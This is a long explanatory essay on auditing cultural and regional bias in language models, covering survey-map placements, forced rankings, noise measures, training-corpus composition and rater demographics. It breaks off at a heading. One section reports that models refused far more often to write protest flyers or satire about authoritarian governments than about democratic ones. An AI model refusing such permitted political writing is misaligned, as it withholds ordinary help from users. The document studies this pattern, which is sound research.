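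Other researchers plot a model's values as a point on a map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised a map that places countries along two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to tolerance, trust and having a say in decisions. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, national pride and respect for authority, to secular-rational values.

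The answers to ten survey questions determine a country's position. The questions include how important God is in the respondent's life, whether they have ever signed a petition, and how justifiable they consider abortion on a scale from 1 to 10. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the two combinations of answers along which countries differ most, and these become the axes.

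In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues applied the same calculation to five of OpenAI's GPT models and compared the results with those for 107 countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) recount in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that the models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which Tao and colleagues attributed to the training data. The study became widely cited, probably because a dot next to a country's name is easier to remember than a table of similarity scores.

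However, the map reduces ten answers to two numbers, so two models can give different answers to several questions and still appear at the same point.

### Twenty million forced choices

Another approach is to make a model rank places. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. They wrote 311 comparisons, such as which place is safer, has better bread or has smarter people, and applied them to 197 countries and to selections of states, cities and neighbourhoods in Brazil, Britain and the United States. They instructed the model to reply with only the name of a place, adding "You have to pick one."

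The researchers had the model compare every pair of countries twice, once in each order, because for some questions it always picked whichever country came first. That took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries per question. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and otherwise scored zero. Its total could range from −196 to 196.

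Richer and better-documented places usually ranked high. For "smarter", all the high-income countries were in the top group, most African countries were in the bottom group, and Chad came last. France came first for bread and for artistic people. Inside Brazil, the model ranked São Paulo well above Amazonas for smartness, and in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro it ranked whiter or richer neighbourhoods higher for beauty. But Iran came top for poetry, Costa Rica came top for "vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria did well for music.

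The University of Oxford's announcement of the audit, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), goes further than the evidence. Showing that a model amplifies inequality requires comparing its rankings with an outside measure, such as people's beliefs about the same countries or actual differences between them. Kerche and colleagues left comparisons with other measures for later papers.

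#### What a forced ranking shows about ordinary answers

Few people ask an assistant whether Finns are smarter than Chadians, and those who do will probably be told that there are many kinds of intelligence. Even when told to pick one country, GPT-4o-mini declared a tie or refused in about 16% of the comparisons, most often on insulting topics such as ugliness and stupidity. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a choice suppresses nuance that real users would see.

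It also hides how strong a preference is. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which makes a model pick its likeliest word almost every time. At that setting, a model that gives one country a 60% probability and the other 40% will choose the first about 98% of the time. A country that wins every comparison narrowly therefore gets the same score as one that wins by a wide margin. The low temperature also makes it less impressive that 97% of the answers were the same on repetition.

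The choices didn't form a consistent order either. A model might choose country A over B and B over C, but then choose C over A. The researchers built the final ranking from these separate choices, and the model may not store anything like it.

Letting a model express no preference can change the result completely. Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited that study in *Randomness, Not Representation* and found that its main findings didn't hold up when a model could say it was indifferent.

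The rankings still have some value. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT an ordinary question, "What is the best country in the world?", it discussed several criteria, but the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western. That is only one reply, but it suggests that the associations also appear in ordinary answers. They could also matter when a company uses a model to shortlist cities for a new office, which is a real forced choice. It seems best to use forced rankings to find suspicious associations, and then open questions to check whether users ever see them.

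### Separating values from noise

A person asked about abortion twice in one afternoon will usually give the same answer. Models are less consistent, so a difference between two models may come from chance or from the wording of the question. Nguyen and Ahmad, of the University of Washington, measured how often this happens on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

They tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers on the ten questions, and used 88 countries with complete survey data to draw the map. Each model answered every question under 30 instructions. Ten were neutral, such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Ten were friendly, with phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and ten were what the researchers call combative, although one example, "Be direct and give your candid response", is mild. They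 also repeated one neutral version ten times to measure chance variation.

For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how spread out a set of answers is. σ_seed is the spread when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the spread across the 30 instructions, and σ_culture is the spread between the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, a single model's answers vary more than the models differ from each other.

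GPT-4o's answers were unstable on a question about which aims a country should put first, such as maintaining order or protecting free speech. Its σ_seed was 0.42, its σ_prompt was 1.14, and σ_culture was 0.67. The ratio is (0.42 + 1.14) ÷ 0.67, or about 2.3, so a single answer to this question is very weak evidence of how GPT-4o differs from other models.

After excluding refusals, 117 pairs of a model and a question were usable. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of them, or 42%, and above 2 for 14. The highest ratio, 5.56, was for the Arabic-targeted model AceGPT-7B on abortion. Abortion was also the least reliable question overall, with a median ratio of 1.38, while the question about which qualities children should learn had a median of 0. Bigger models weren't always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

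The 42% figure can be disputed in both directions. Adding the two kinds of noise gives a higher total than the usual formula for independent sources of error, which makes the ratio look worse. But the researchers couldn't fully measure chance variation in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which makes those models look better.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee stable answers. On how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57, yet its answers to 25 of the 29 other instructions differed from its answer to the first. The ratio was low because the models disagreed so much with each other on this question.

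#### Moving across the map by changing the tone

Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. On average, both friendly and combative instructions pushed models towards self-expression and secular values. A researcher could therefore make a model look somewhat more Scandinavian by using a friendlier tone.

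Despite all this, the models still leaned Western. Ten of the 12 could be placed on the map, and with neutral instructions all ten fell in the self-expression half. Their average position was 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models.

This is consistent with the 42%. Because σ_culture measures the spread between models, a high ratio means that the test can't reliably distinguish the models. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answers, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratios would be high, but the models would still lean Western.

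The models Nguyen and Ahmad tested were only loosely clustered, though. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were about three units apart, even though they come from the same company. Two small Qwen models were so secular that their scores were above the top of the chart. The average of the ten models is close to the earlier result partly because large differences cancel out.

#### Chinese and Arabic models

The three Qwen models also all fell in the self-expression half, with no clear pattern by size, although their Chinese developer trained them heavily on Chinese text. If the training data explain the Western lean, models built for other populations should fall closer to those populations.

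The researchers couldn't place AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, because it refused to answer the question about pride in its nationality. When the researchers used the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, the model landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, far from the Arab world. They warn against relying on that position because it depends on the substituted answer.

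Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean may have as much to do with the survey as with the training data. That's plausible, but their test of the training-data explanation is weak. They asked every question in English, even when testing models meant for Chinese and Arabic speakers. Extra Arabic training also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from other text. Still, the results are evidence against the simple prediction that a model will have the values of the country it was built for.

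#### Reversing the order of the options

Khan and colleagues compared the noise with differences between countries, which the noise-to-signal ratio doesn't do. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied whether the options were listed from "very important" down to "not at all important" or in reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words.

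Neither change affects what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that. Reversing a list can therefore shift a model's answer by more than countries typically differ in opinion, which is a serious problem for any claim that a model is closer to Brazil than to Mexico.

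They also tested whether a few topics can represent a whole culture. When they grouped models and countries by only some cultural dimensions, the groups were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions they included. A model that resembles Japan on work and authority might not resemble it on religion or family.

Steering, or telling a model which culture to answer for, also worked poorly. Even with carefully optimised prompts, Khan and colleagues got erratic answers unlike those of any human population. Durmus and colleagues had more success moving answers towards those of a named country, but the results could be caricatures. Asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, their model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, though only about 31% of Russians held that view.

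### Criticism of leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that models tended to be reluctant to criticise authoritarian rulers, although one would expect the reverse if they simply had Western liberal values. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews the company's content decisions. In March 2026 it asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The requests were in English and came from Australia.

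The models refused 14% of requests about places that permit political criticism and 34% of requests about places that punish it. A flyer or poem that contained no criticism also counted as a refusal. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The margin of error is 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

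The permissive group consisted of the United States, Britain, Chile, Japan and Taiwan, and the restrictive group of China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Cambodia and Turkey. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reported this as a contrast between the West and authoritarian countries, which is not quite right. Taiwan was an exception, with a higher refusal rate than one of the restrictive places even though it protects free speech.

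The lean changed when the Board asked the models for opinions instead of flyers. The models refused 41% of the time for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, which fits the Western lean in the surveys. But they were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for the permissive governments, so some of these answers may reflect concern for the user's safety rather than approval of the government.

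A single model can lean towards different countries on different subjects. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's answers on values were closest to those of Americans. In the Board's study, however, 84% of its 56 usable answers about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, compared with 2% for Turkey. The samples are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

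The Board couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training text, the later training or deliberate restrictions. Testing several kinds of request helps find omissions, because a model can describe democratic values fluently and still refuse to help someone in Brisbane express what Thai or Saudi dissidents would say about their rulers.

### When to report a survey result

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend several safeguards, and the other studies suggest more. Someone who wants to publish a claim about a model's values should be able to meet these conditions:

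- Choose the instructions before seeing any results, and then repeat the test with at least one other tone and with the answer options reversed. If the conclusion changes, report the change and drop the conclusion.
- Keep the survey's own wording. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" to get around refusals, and this became their least reliable question. Its median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when they went back to "How important is God".
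- Let the model refuse or say that it has no preference, and report how often it does. Refusals cluster on topics such as abortion and national pride, where countries differ most, so leaving them out quietly will distort the comparison.
- Give a range with every score or position, and make no cultural claims from questions whose noise-to-signal ratio is above 1. This is a demanding rule. A typical model in the study would lose four of its ten questions, and a position on the map requires all ten. Only Qwen2.5-3B would keep them all, and it is one of the models that fell off the top of the chart, so steady answers don't guarantee a meaningful position.
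- Before calling a model close to a country, check how close the country is to average world opinion, and name the other countries that score about the same.
- State the model's version, the date, the language and the topics, and don't extend the claim beyond them.

Some findings are safe to report, such as GPT-4o rating homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability under all 30 English instructions in May 2026. But the claim that GPT-4o has Danish values would need far better evidence than any of these studies provides.

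## Tracing an omission to the training text

Researchers can find out whether a regional perspective is scarce in the training corpus by counting documents. They need a training experiment to show that the scarcity caused an omission, and they have run only a few of those. Even so, people who find a regional omission usually blame the corpus.

### Counting languages and countries

Language is the easiest thing to count. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its share. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hausa, with 54 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0001% of websites, while German, with 95 million, accounts for 5.4%.

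A website can have one page or a million, so it's worth counting documents and words too. Most open corpora start from the non-profit Common Crawl's archive of web pages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a corpus of languages other than English, classified about 40% of the archive's documents as English. English has a much larger lead after processing. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts FineWeb, the English corpus, at over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and FineWeb2 at over 3 trillion words. Part of the gap comes from differences in method. FineWeb includes an extra year of crawls. It was also cleared of near-duplicates only within each crawl, as *GneissWeb* (2025) explains, so a page that turned up in ten crawls may be in the corpus ten times.

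Few companies publish the language shares of their training data. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that multilingual text made up 8% of the training data for Meta's Llama 3 and about 2% for Llama 2. It has no figures for GPT-4 or the Mistral models.

Countries are harder to count, because a page in English or Spanish could come from almost anywhere. The usual clue is the ending of the web address. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, European endings such as .de account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. Another 45% of pages end in .com or .net, which don't indicate a country. The mix was more lopsided in 2009, when .com and .net made up 80% of pages and African endings 0.03%. Specialised datasets may be worse than the web. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and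 video datasets in which less than 0.2% of the data, on average, came from South America.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to label all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 by region. Their program looks for an explicit locale setting in the web address, then checks the site against a table compiled from past crawls, and finally falls back on the address's country ending. It found a region for 25.6% of documents. The researchers compared samples of these labels with the web server's location and the locale declared in the page's code. Even the labels with the highest confidence matched the declared locale only 41% of the time and the server location only 22%. A mismatch isn't always an error, since a French server can host Egyptian recipes. Still, an estimate that 2% of a corpus is Kenyan, for example, should carry a wide margin of error.

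A rough count is possible without downloading anything. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, explains how to search a Common Crawl index online, and the index lists each page's language and the ending of its web address.

A high count for a country doesn't guarantee that its people's views are in the corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that the FineWeb corpora contain 118 million articles from state media. Where the government controls the press, much of the local text may give only the government's view. Language counts have a similar weakness, because nearly all the Portuguese text in a corpus can be Brazilian. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) offers 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese for this reason, though news sites dominate it. Old books may not help either. In the open collection *Common Corpus* (2025), the set of public-domain books in Latin is about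 ten times as large as the set of Portuguese books and newspapers.

### How processing changes the mix

The crawl is somewhat biased towards English. Common Crawl has set its crawler to request English content, so a site with English and Swahili versions may well supply the English one. In December 2024 it launched a project in which speakers of other languages help reduce the overrepresentation of English.

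Next, a program identifies the language of each document, and its mistakes can remove most of a community's text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label web text in 109 languages and tested eight popular programs on it and on five older test sets. No program did well on every kind of text, and the older tests had overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. One reason is that these programs learn smaller languages mostly from religious text. GlotLID, for instance, tends to select religious text when it sorts web pages. A corpus sorted this way could contain a fair amount of text in a language but almost nothing about ageing parents except passages from the Bible.

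Filters that select English text can also reject some of it. *AboutMe* (2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their websites to infer where pages came from. Most language filters gave the highest English scores to pages from North America, northern Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Pages from elsewhere scored lower partly because they included paragraphs in a local language, and partly because the filters misidentified English text that contained foreign names and places. FineWeb's cut-off is a score of 0.65, and an English essay about a family in Lahore, with some of the conversation in Urdu, could plausibly fall below it.

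Quality filters come next. Several of those in *AboutMe* gave low scores to pages from Asia, but the effect varies between filters. *QuRating* (2024) selected text by ratings such as writing style and educational value, and found weaker effects on geography than on occupation, with only a mild preference for European sites.

Filters may also respond to style more than substance. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes a test in which documents were rewritten in the format of Wikipedia articles. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb restricted to educational text, reversed its decision on about 7% of them and let in documents it would have rejected. Knowledge shared in forum posts and family blogs is therefore probably at a disadvantage. The amount of text kept also depends heavily on the cut-off score. *GneissWeb*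 reports that FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion tokens at a minimum score of 3 and 5.4 trillion at 2.

The same cut-off could also be too strict for one language and too lenient for another. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb2 and found that their quality profiles differed substantially, probably because the languages' websites differ.

Deduplication removed three-quarters of the documents that had survived the earlier filters for Olmo 3. Few studies seem to have examined its effect on regional balance. It could increase smaller places' share of the text, because it reduces a story reprinted by hundreds of American sites to one copy but keeps an essay that appeared only once.

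A developer can measure all these effects directly by asking people from Honduras to collect a few hundred local pages they consider good, collecting the same number from Ohio, and running both sets through the pipeline. The step that removes a larger share of the Honduran pages is the one to fix.

### Tracing single items with MEMOED

Totals for a country don't show whether the corpus connects that country with a particular topic. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for checking this, called MEMOED, and applies it to OLMo-7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI with a searchable corpus.

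The researchers gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and had it continue each one 100 times. They did this for 110 cultures, for food and for clothing, and had another model extract the items, such as miso soup. MEMOED then checks whether the corpus links an item to a culture:

1. **Find the contributory documents.** These mention both the item and the culture and are mainly about that culture. For each document, calculate

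   signal = log₂(mentions of this culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures)

If the signal is 0 or more, the document counts as contributory as long as the item and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is the most text the model could take in at once. If the signal is between −1 and 0, they have to be within two sentences of each other. Documents below −1 don't count. A culture's contribution score is the number of contributory documents divided by the number of all documents that mention the item. Its z-score is how many standard deviations its contribution score is above the average for all the cultures for which the model produced the item. A culture with a z-score of at least 2.6 has a "memorised association" with the item. If the model produced the item for five cultures or fewer, the culture with the highest contribution score qualifies instead, provided that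 score is above 1/110.

Suppose a page mentions Malaysia six times and other cultures nine times. Its signal is log₂(6/9), or about −0.58, so the page counts only if the dish appears within two sentences of a mention of Malaysia. Now suppose the model produced the dish for ten cultures, and the contribution score is 0.30 for Malaysia and 0.02 for each of the others. The average is 0.048 and the standard deviation is 0.084, so Malaysia's z-score is 3.0 and the dish is classed as memorised.

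This rule works badly for things that several cultures share. If Indonesia also scored 0.30, both countries would have a z-score of 2.0 and the dish would count as memorised for neither. The highest z-score possible among n cultures is √(n − 1), so an item that the model produced for six or seven cultures cannot reach 2.6, however strong the link is. In the actual results, MEMOED classed biryani as memorised for India but as borrowed from another culture when the model produced it for Pakistan, where people also eat it.

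#### What OLMo-7B had memorised

Memorised associations made up 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct clothing items that the model produced, but only 4.1% of all food responses and 0.8% of all clothing responses. Items that the model produced for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice and jeans, accounted for 79% of food responses and 91% of clothing responses. Nearly all of these widespread clothing items were at least 1,000 times as common in the corpus as the memorised ones.

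The model had memorised at least one food item for 97 of the 110 cultures but a clothing item for only 45, and some cultures had no memorised items at all. Memorised items made up 42% of food responses for Mexico and none for Trinidad. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model also gave some cultures items from better-documented ones, such as kimonos for South Koreans.

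This is good evidence that scarcity and omission go together, at least in one fairly small model. It doesn't prove that scarcity causes omission, because Li and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the contributory documents to see whether the items disappeared. The openings also named the culture, so the results show what the model produces when someone mentions Trinidad. Its default answers may contain even less about it.

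Someone could adapt the method to the ageing parent question by searching a corpus for documents that mention eldest sons, elderly parents and a given country. Views are harder to search for than dishes because people express them in many ways, and the search would count a page that condemns the custom the same as one that defends it. Someone who knows the country has to read a sample before trusting the count.

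### American English through the pipeline

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, including different spellings and different words for the same thing, and checked whether the American forms were favored at every stage.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretraining corpora | American share of paired spellings | 73% to 87% |
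| Six pretraining corpora | American share of paired vocabulary | 61% to 75% |
| 21 datasets for later training | American share of 28.9 million matches | 76% |
| Nine tokenizers | Extra pieces for British vocabulary | 13% to 19% |
| Ten models | Model's probability for the British version of a sentence | Lower in all ten |
| Ten models | Answers classed as American when the prompt asks for "English" | 66% to 79% |

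A tokenizer splits text into pieces before a model processes it. A form split into more pieces was usually less common in the text used to design the tokenizer. For spelling, the difference in pieces was only about 3% to 5%, and one Italian tokenizer slightly favoured British forms. The probability test used pairs of sentences that differed in a single form and had the same number of pieces, so the splitting can't explain the result. In all five model families, the gap was wider after instruction and preference training.

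Asking for British English reduced the American share of answers to between 30% and 70%, depending on the model and the type of question. StableLM 2, from a British company, barely changed, going from 74% American to 70% on one set of questions. Its tokenizer splits the test words exactly as GPT-4's does, which suggests that a model can get American conventions from reused parts, regardless of where its developer is based.

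The audit shows a consistent lean, but it doesn't show that each stage causes the next. It's also unclear what share would be fair, because the United States has several times as many people as Britain, but many other countries use British conventions. Some forms that count as American, such as "-ize" spellings, are also acceptable in Britain.

Dialect markers reveal even less about viewpoints. A blogger in Karachi with an American spell-checker may write "color" while defending the eldest son's duty to his ageing parents. A page with "colour" may come from Leeds, Lagos or Lahore, where people are likely to disagree about that duty. Asking for British English changes the spelling of an answer, but there's no reason to expect it to add a mention of the eldest son's duty. Markers are useful for finding the stages at which a regional lean appears, because a program can count them in billions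 of documents, but they can't replace reading the documents for their views on the topic.

### Whether more local text fixes the omission

If scarce text causes omissions, models should represent well-documented societies more accurately. Kazemi and colleagues tested this with 94 questions from the World Values Survey and 21 country-language pairs. They asked GPT-4o each question in the local language and told it to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an answer as an error if it was at least 50% above or below the real average. The language's share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo.

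The scoring rule is rather odd, because it counts an answer of 3 as an error when the real average on a ten-point scale is 2, but not an answer of 5 when the real average is 8, even though 5 is further off. The researchers also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate despite having 1.2% of websites. Including it would probably have weakened the link between web share and errors. Countries with little web text also tend to be poorer, and several have heavy censorship, so poverty and censorship may explain part of the link.

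Both calculations used the same web shares, so the amount of text online can't explain why the link was so much weaker for GPT-4o than for the other model. OpenAI must have changed something else, perhaps which text it selected or how it trained the model afterwards.

#### Population and wealth

A country's population and wealth don't predict how well models handle its English. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) tested two families of open models, OPT and BLOOM, on English tweets from the areas around 927 airports in 130 countries. Each sample had one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "family" and "money", to keep the topics similar. The study measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model.

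Both families did best on tweets from the United States and Britain and badly on those from India, Malaysia and the Philippines. Population, income per person and international air travel didn't explain the pattern. The two families had very similar results despite their different training corpora. Dunn and colleagues didn't know which countries the training text came from, so they couldn't test whether the amount of local text was the cause. High perplexity may also reflect unfamiliar names, slang or a mixture of languages rather than missing knowledge.

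#### Training experiments

The clearest evidence that a lack of local text does harm comes from *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026). To isolate the effect of local text, researchers have to train models that differ only in their text. *MAPLE* did this with English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, training small models from scratch, all on 41.9 billion tokens. Models trained on one continent's news predicted that continent's articles better than other continents' articles. Leaving a continent out of the mix made the model worse at predicting that continent's news, and labels naming the place didn't make up for the missing text.

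The same experiment shows why adding text may not be enough. The researchers wrote 1,700 questions whose answers differ by country, such as which agency releases census numbers. They asked each question about two countries and checked whether the model moved towards the right answer both times. A model trained on news from all four continents did so for only 6% of these pairs when it had one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and for 21% when it had three billion. The training text included the relevant news, and the prompt named the country, but the models usually failed to connect the two.

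Mukherjee and colleagues then trained the same models with each article's web address, country and continent written above it. The rates rose to 7.8% and 24%. The gains are small, and all the models are tiny by current standards, so it's unclear how much this would help a large one. Trying it takes little work, though, because the addresses are already in the crawl. In a separate comparison of how well models predicted news, the web address alone gave most of the benefit.

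*No Filter* (2024) tested how filtering training data to English affects models that match pictures to captions. Compared with English-only pairs, training on pairs from around the world raised scores by 2.2 points on photos of household objects from different countries and by 2.5 on landmarks. It lowered scores by 0.6 points on ImageNet, a standard test, and by 3 to 4 on matching pictures with captions. A team that looks only at the standard tests would therefore choose the English filter.

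Adding material about a region can improve test scores. Synthetic multiple-choice questions about regional cultures made up about 10% of one training mixture for *Marco-MoE* (2026), an open multilingual model, and scores consistently rose on tasks that need local knowledge. Practice with multiple-choice questions may do less for open questions, where the model isn't given the right answer as an option. *MSQA* (2026) also found signs that models built for French users know more about French culture, but calls this trend evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

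The case for training on local text is therefore fairly strong for facts. It is weak for values, because models built for Chinese and Arabic speakers have failed to match local values on surveys. More text in a local language may sometimes also help by improving a model's skill in that language, which *The Masked Advantage* suggests could let the model use knowledge it already has.

Before adding text, a developer should compare the document count with the model's answers to follow-up questions. If the corpus has hardly anything on the eldest son's role and the model can't describe it, adding text is a sensible fix. If the corpus has plenty of documents on the role but the model still can't describe it, the model may be too small or too weak in the language, or a filter may have removed the documents after the count.

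### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders can't run MEMOED on a private corpus, but they can gather indirect evidence. They can search an open corpus such as FineWeb, which is drawn from Common Crawl. Many developers also rely on Common Crawl, so a perspective that is very rare in FineWeb is likely to be rare in their corpora too, unless they bought or commissioned other text. Outsiders can also put the same questions to an open model with a searchable corpus. If that model has the same omission even though its corpus contains plenty of relevant documents, scarcity becomes a less likely explanation for the private model's omission as well.

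Dunn and colleagues suggest that their perplexity test can work for closed models. The tester needs comparable passages written by people in different places and a service that reveals word probabilities, which many services don't do. Published tokenizers also give clues about the training text. Kazemi and colleagues note that GPT-4o's tokenizer cut a Hindi sample from 90 tokens to 31, which suggests that OpenAI had given Hindi more attention. But readers can't tell from a tokenizer what the Hindi training text was about, and the developer may have copied the tokenizer from another company.

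It is also worth asking the developer how much of the training text is in each language and from each country, before and after filtering. Some developers are legally required to publish at least a summary of their training data. Without figures by language and country, an outsider can report only that an omission is consistent with scarce training text.

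## Tracing an omission to preference ratings and tuning

Suppose the corpus has plenty of text about the eldest son's duty and the base model can describe it, but the finished assistant never brings it up. The omission must come from later training or from the way the assistant generates its answers, and preference ratings are a plausible cause.

A developer can start by asking the same open questions of the version saved just before preference tuning. If that version already leaves out the eldest son, the ratings didn't cause the omission, though they may have made it worse. If the omission appears only after tuning, the developer should check who gave the ratings, then which answers they could choose from, and then how training combined their choices.

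### Who gave the ratings

Developers used to publish more about their raters than most do now. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI relied mostly on English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, according to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how the company chose them. Applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection, and the researchers also graded applicants' replies to sensitive prompts. A list of raters' nationalities can therefore be misleading, because an applicant in Manila who often disagreed with the researchers in San Francisco was less likely to be hired.

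Anthropic's raters for a 2022 dataset all lived in the United States. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) counts 115 raters behind the dataset's 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says that several data-work platforms manage the people who choose between outputs, but this description doesn't identify the countries those people live in.

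*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their main models. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model. One covers where data workers live, how much they earn and what protections they have, and another covers the instructions they received. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM earned all 34, so a commercial developer can disclose this information. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but changes to the index may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the 100 items were new and some of the old ones had become stricter.

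Someone asking a developer about its raters should request the rating instructions as well as the raters' countries. If the instructions favour short, decisive answers, a rater who believes in the eldest son's duty may still mark down an answer that covers four views.

The rater is often another AI model. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied. GPT-4 has no regional background to record, but a tester can show it pairs of answers that are equally long and well written and differ only in the view they take, present each pair in both orders, and count how often it prefers each view. This is easier than auditing human raters, so a developer that uses AI ratings should know which views they favor.

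Human ratings can also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often produce a rating without having a real opinion. In two datasets, they found that inconsistencies in the ratings were systematic rather than random. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who finds that raters in one country rejected the eldest son should therefore repeat some of the questions before concluding that the country disapproves of him.

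### What the raters could choose from

Raters can only choose from the answers in front of them. If all four answers recommend an open conversation, a rater in Lahore who believes in the eldest son's duty will pick the best-written one, and the dataset will record a preference for open conversations.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, investigated how often this happens. They used the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which are traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language and chose from four answers to each. Two answers took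 opposite sides on a dimension of values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama 3.3.

Each participant's choices gave a score on each dimension from 0 (fully traditional or survival-oriented) to 1 (fully secular or self-expressive). The researchers scored 21 models on the same requests, using GPT-4o as the judge. In all five countries, people's scores were spread widely over both dimensions. The models' English answers were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

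The 41% figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both. The 59% is not a measure of how many people dislike the models' answers, because the main analysis leaves out every occasion when a participant chose the ordinary Llama reply. Someone who usually chose that reply and otherwise chose traditional ones would count as traditional.

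The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. But most preference datasets are almost entirely in English, so raters mostly see the narrowest set of answers.

Raters usually compare at most four answers, which developers generate by repeatedly asking a model the same question. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a set of four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Many Americans preferred such answers too. Hiring raters in more countries therefore won't solve the problem unless developers also change which answers those raters see.

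#### Asking for four different answers at once

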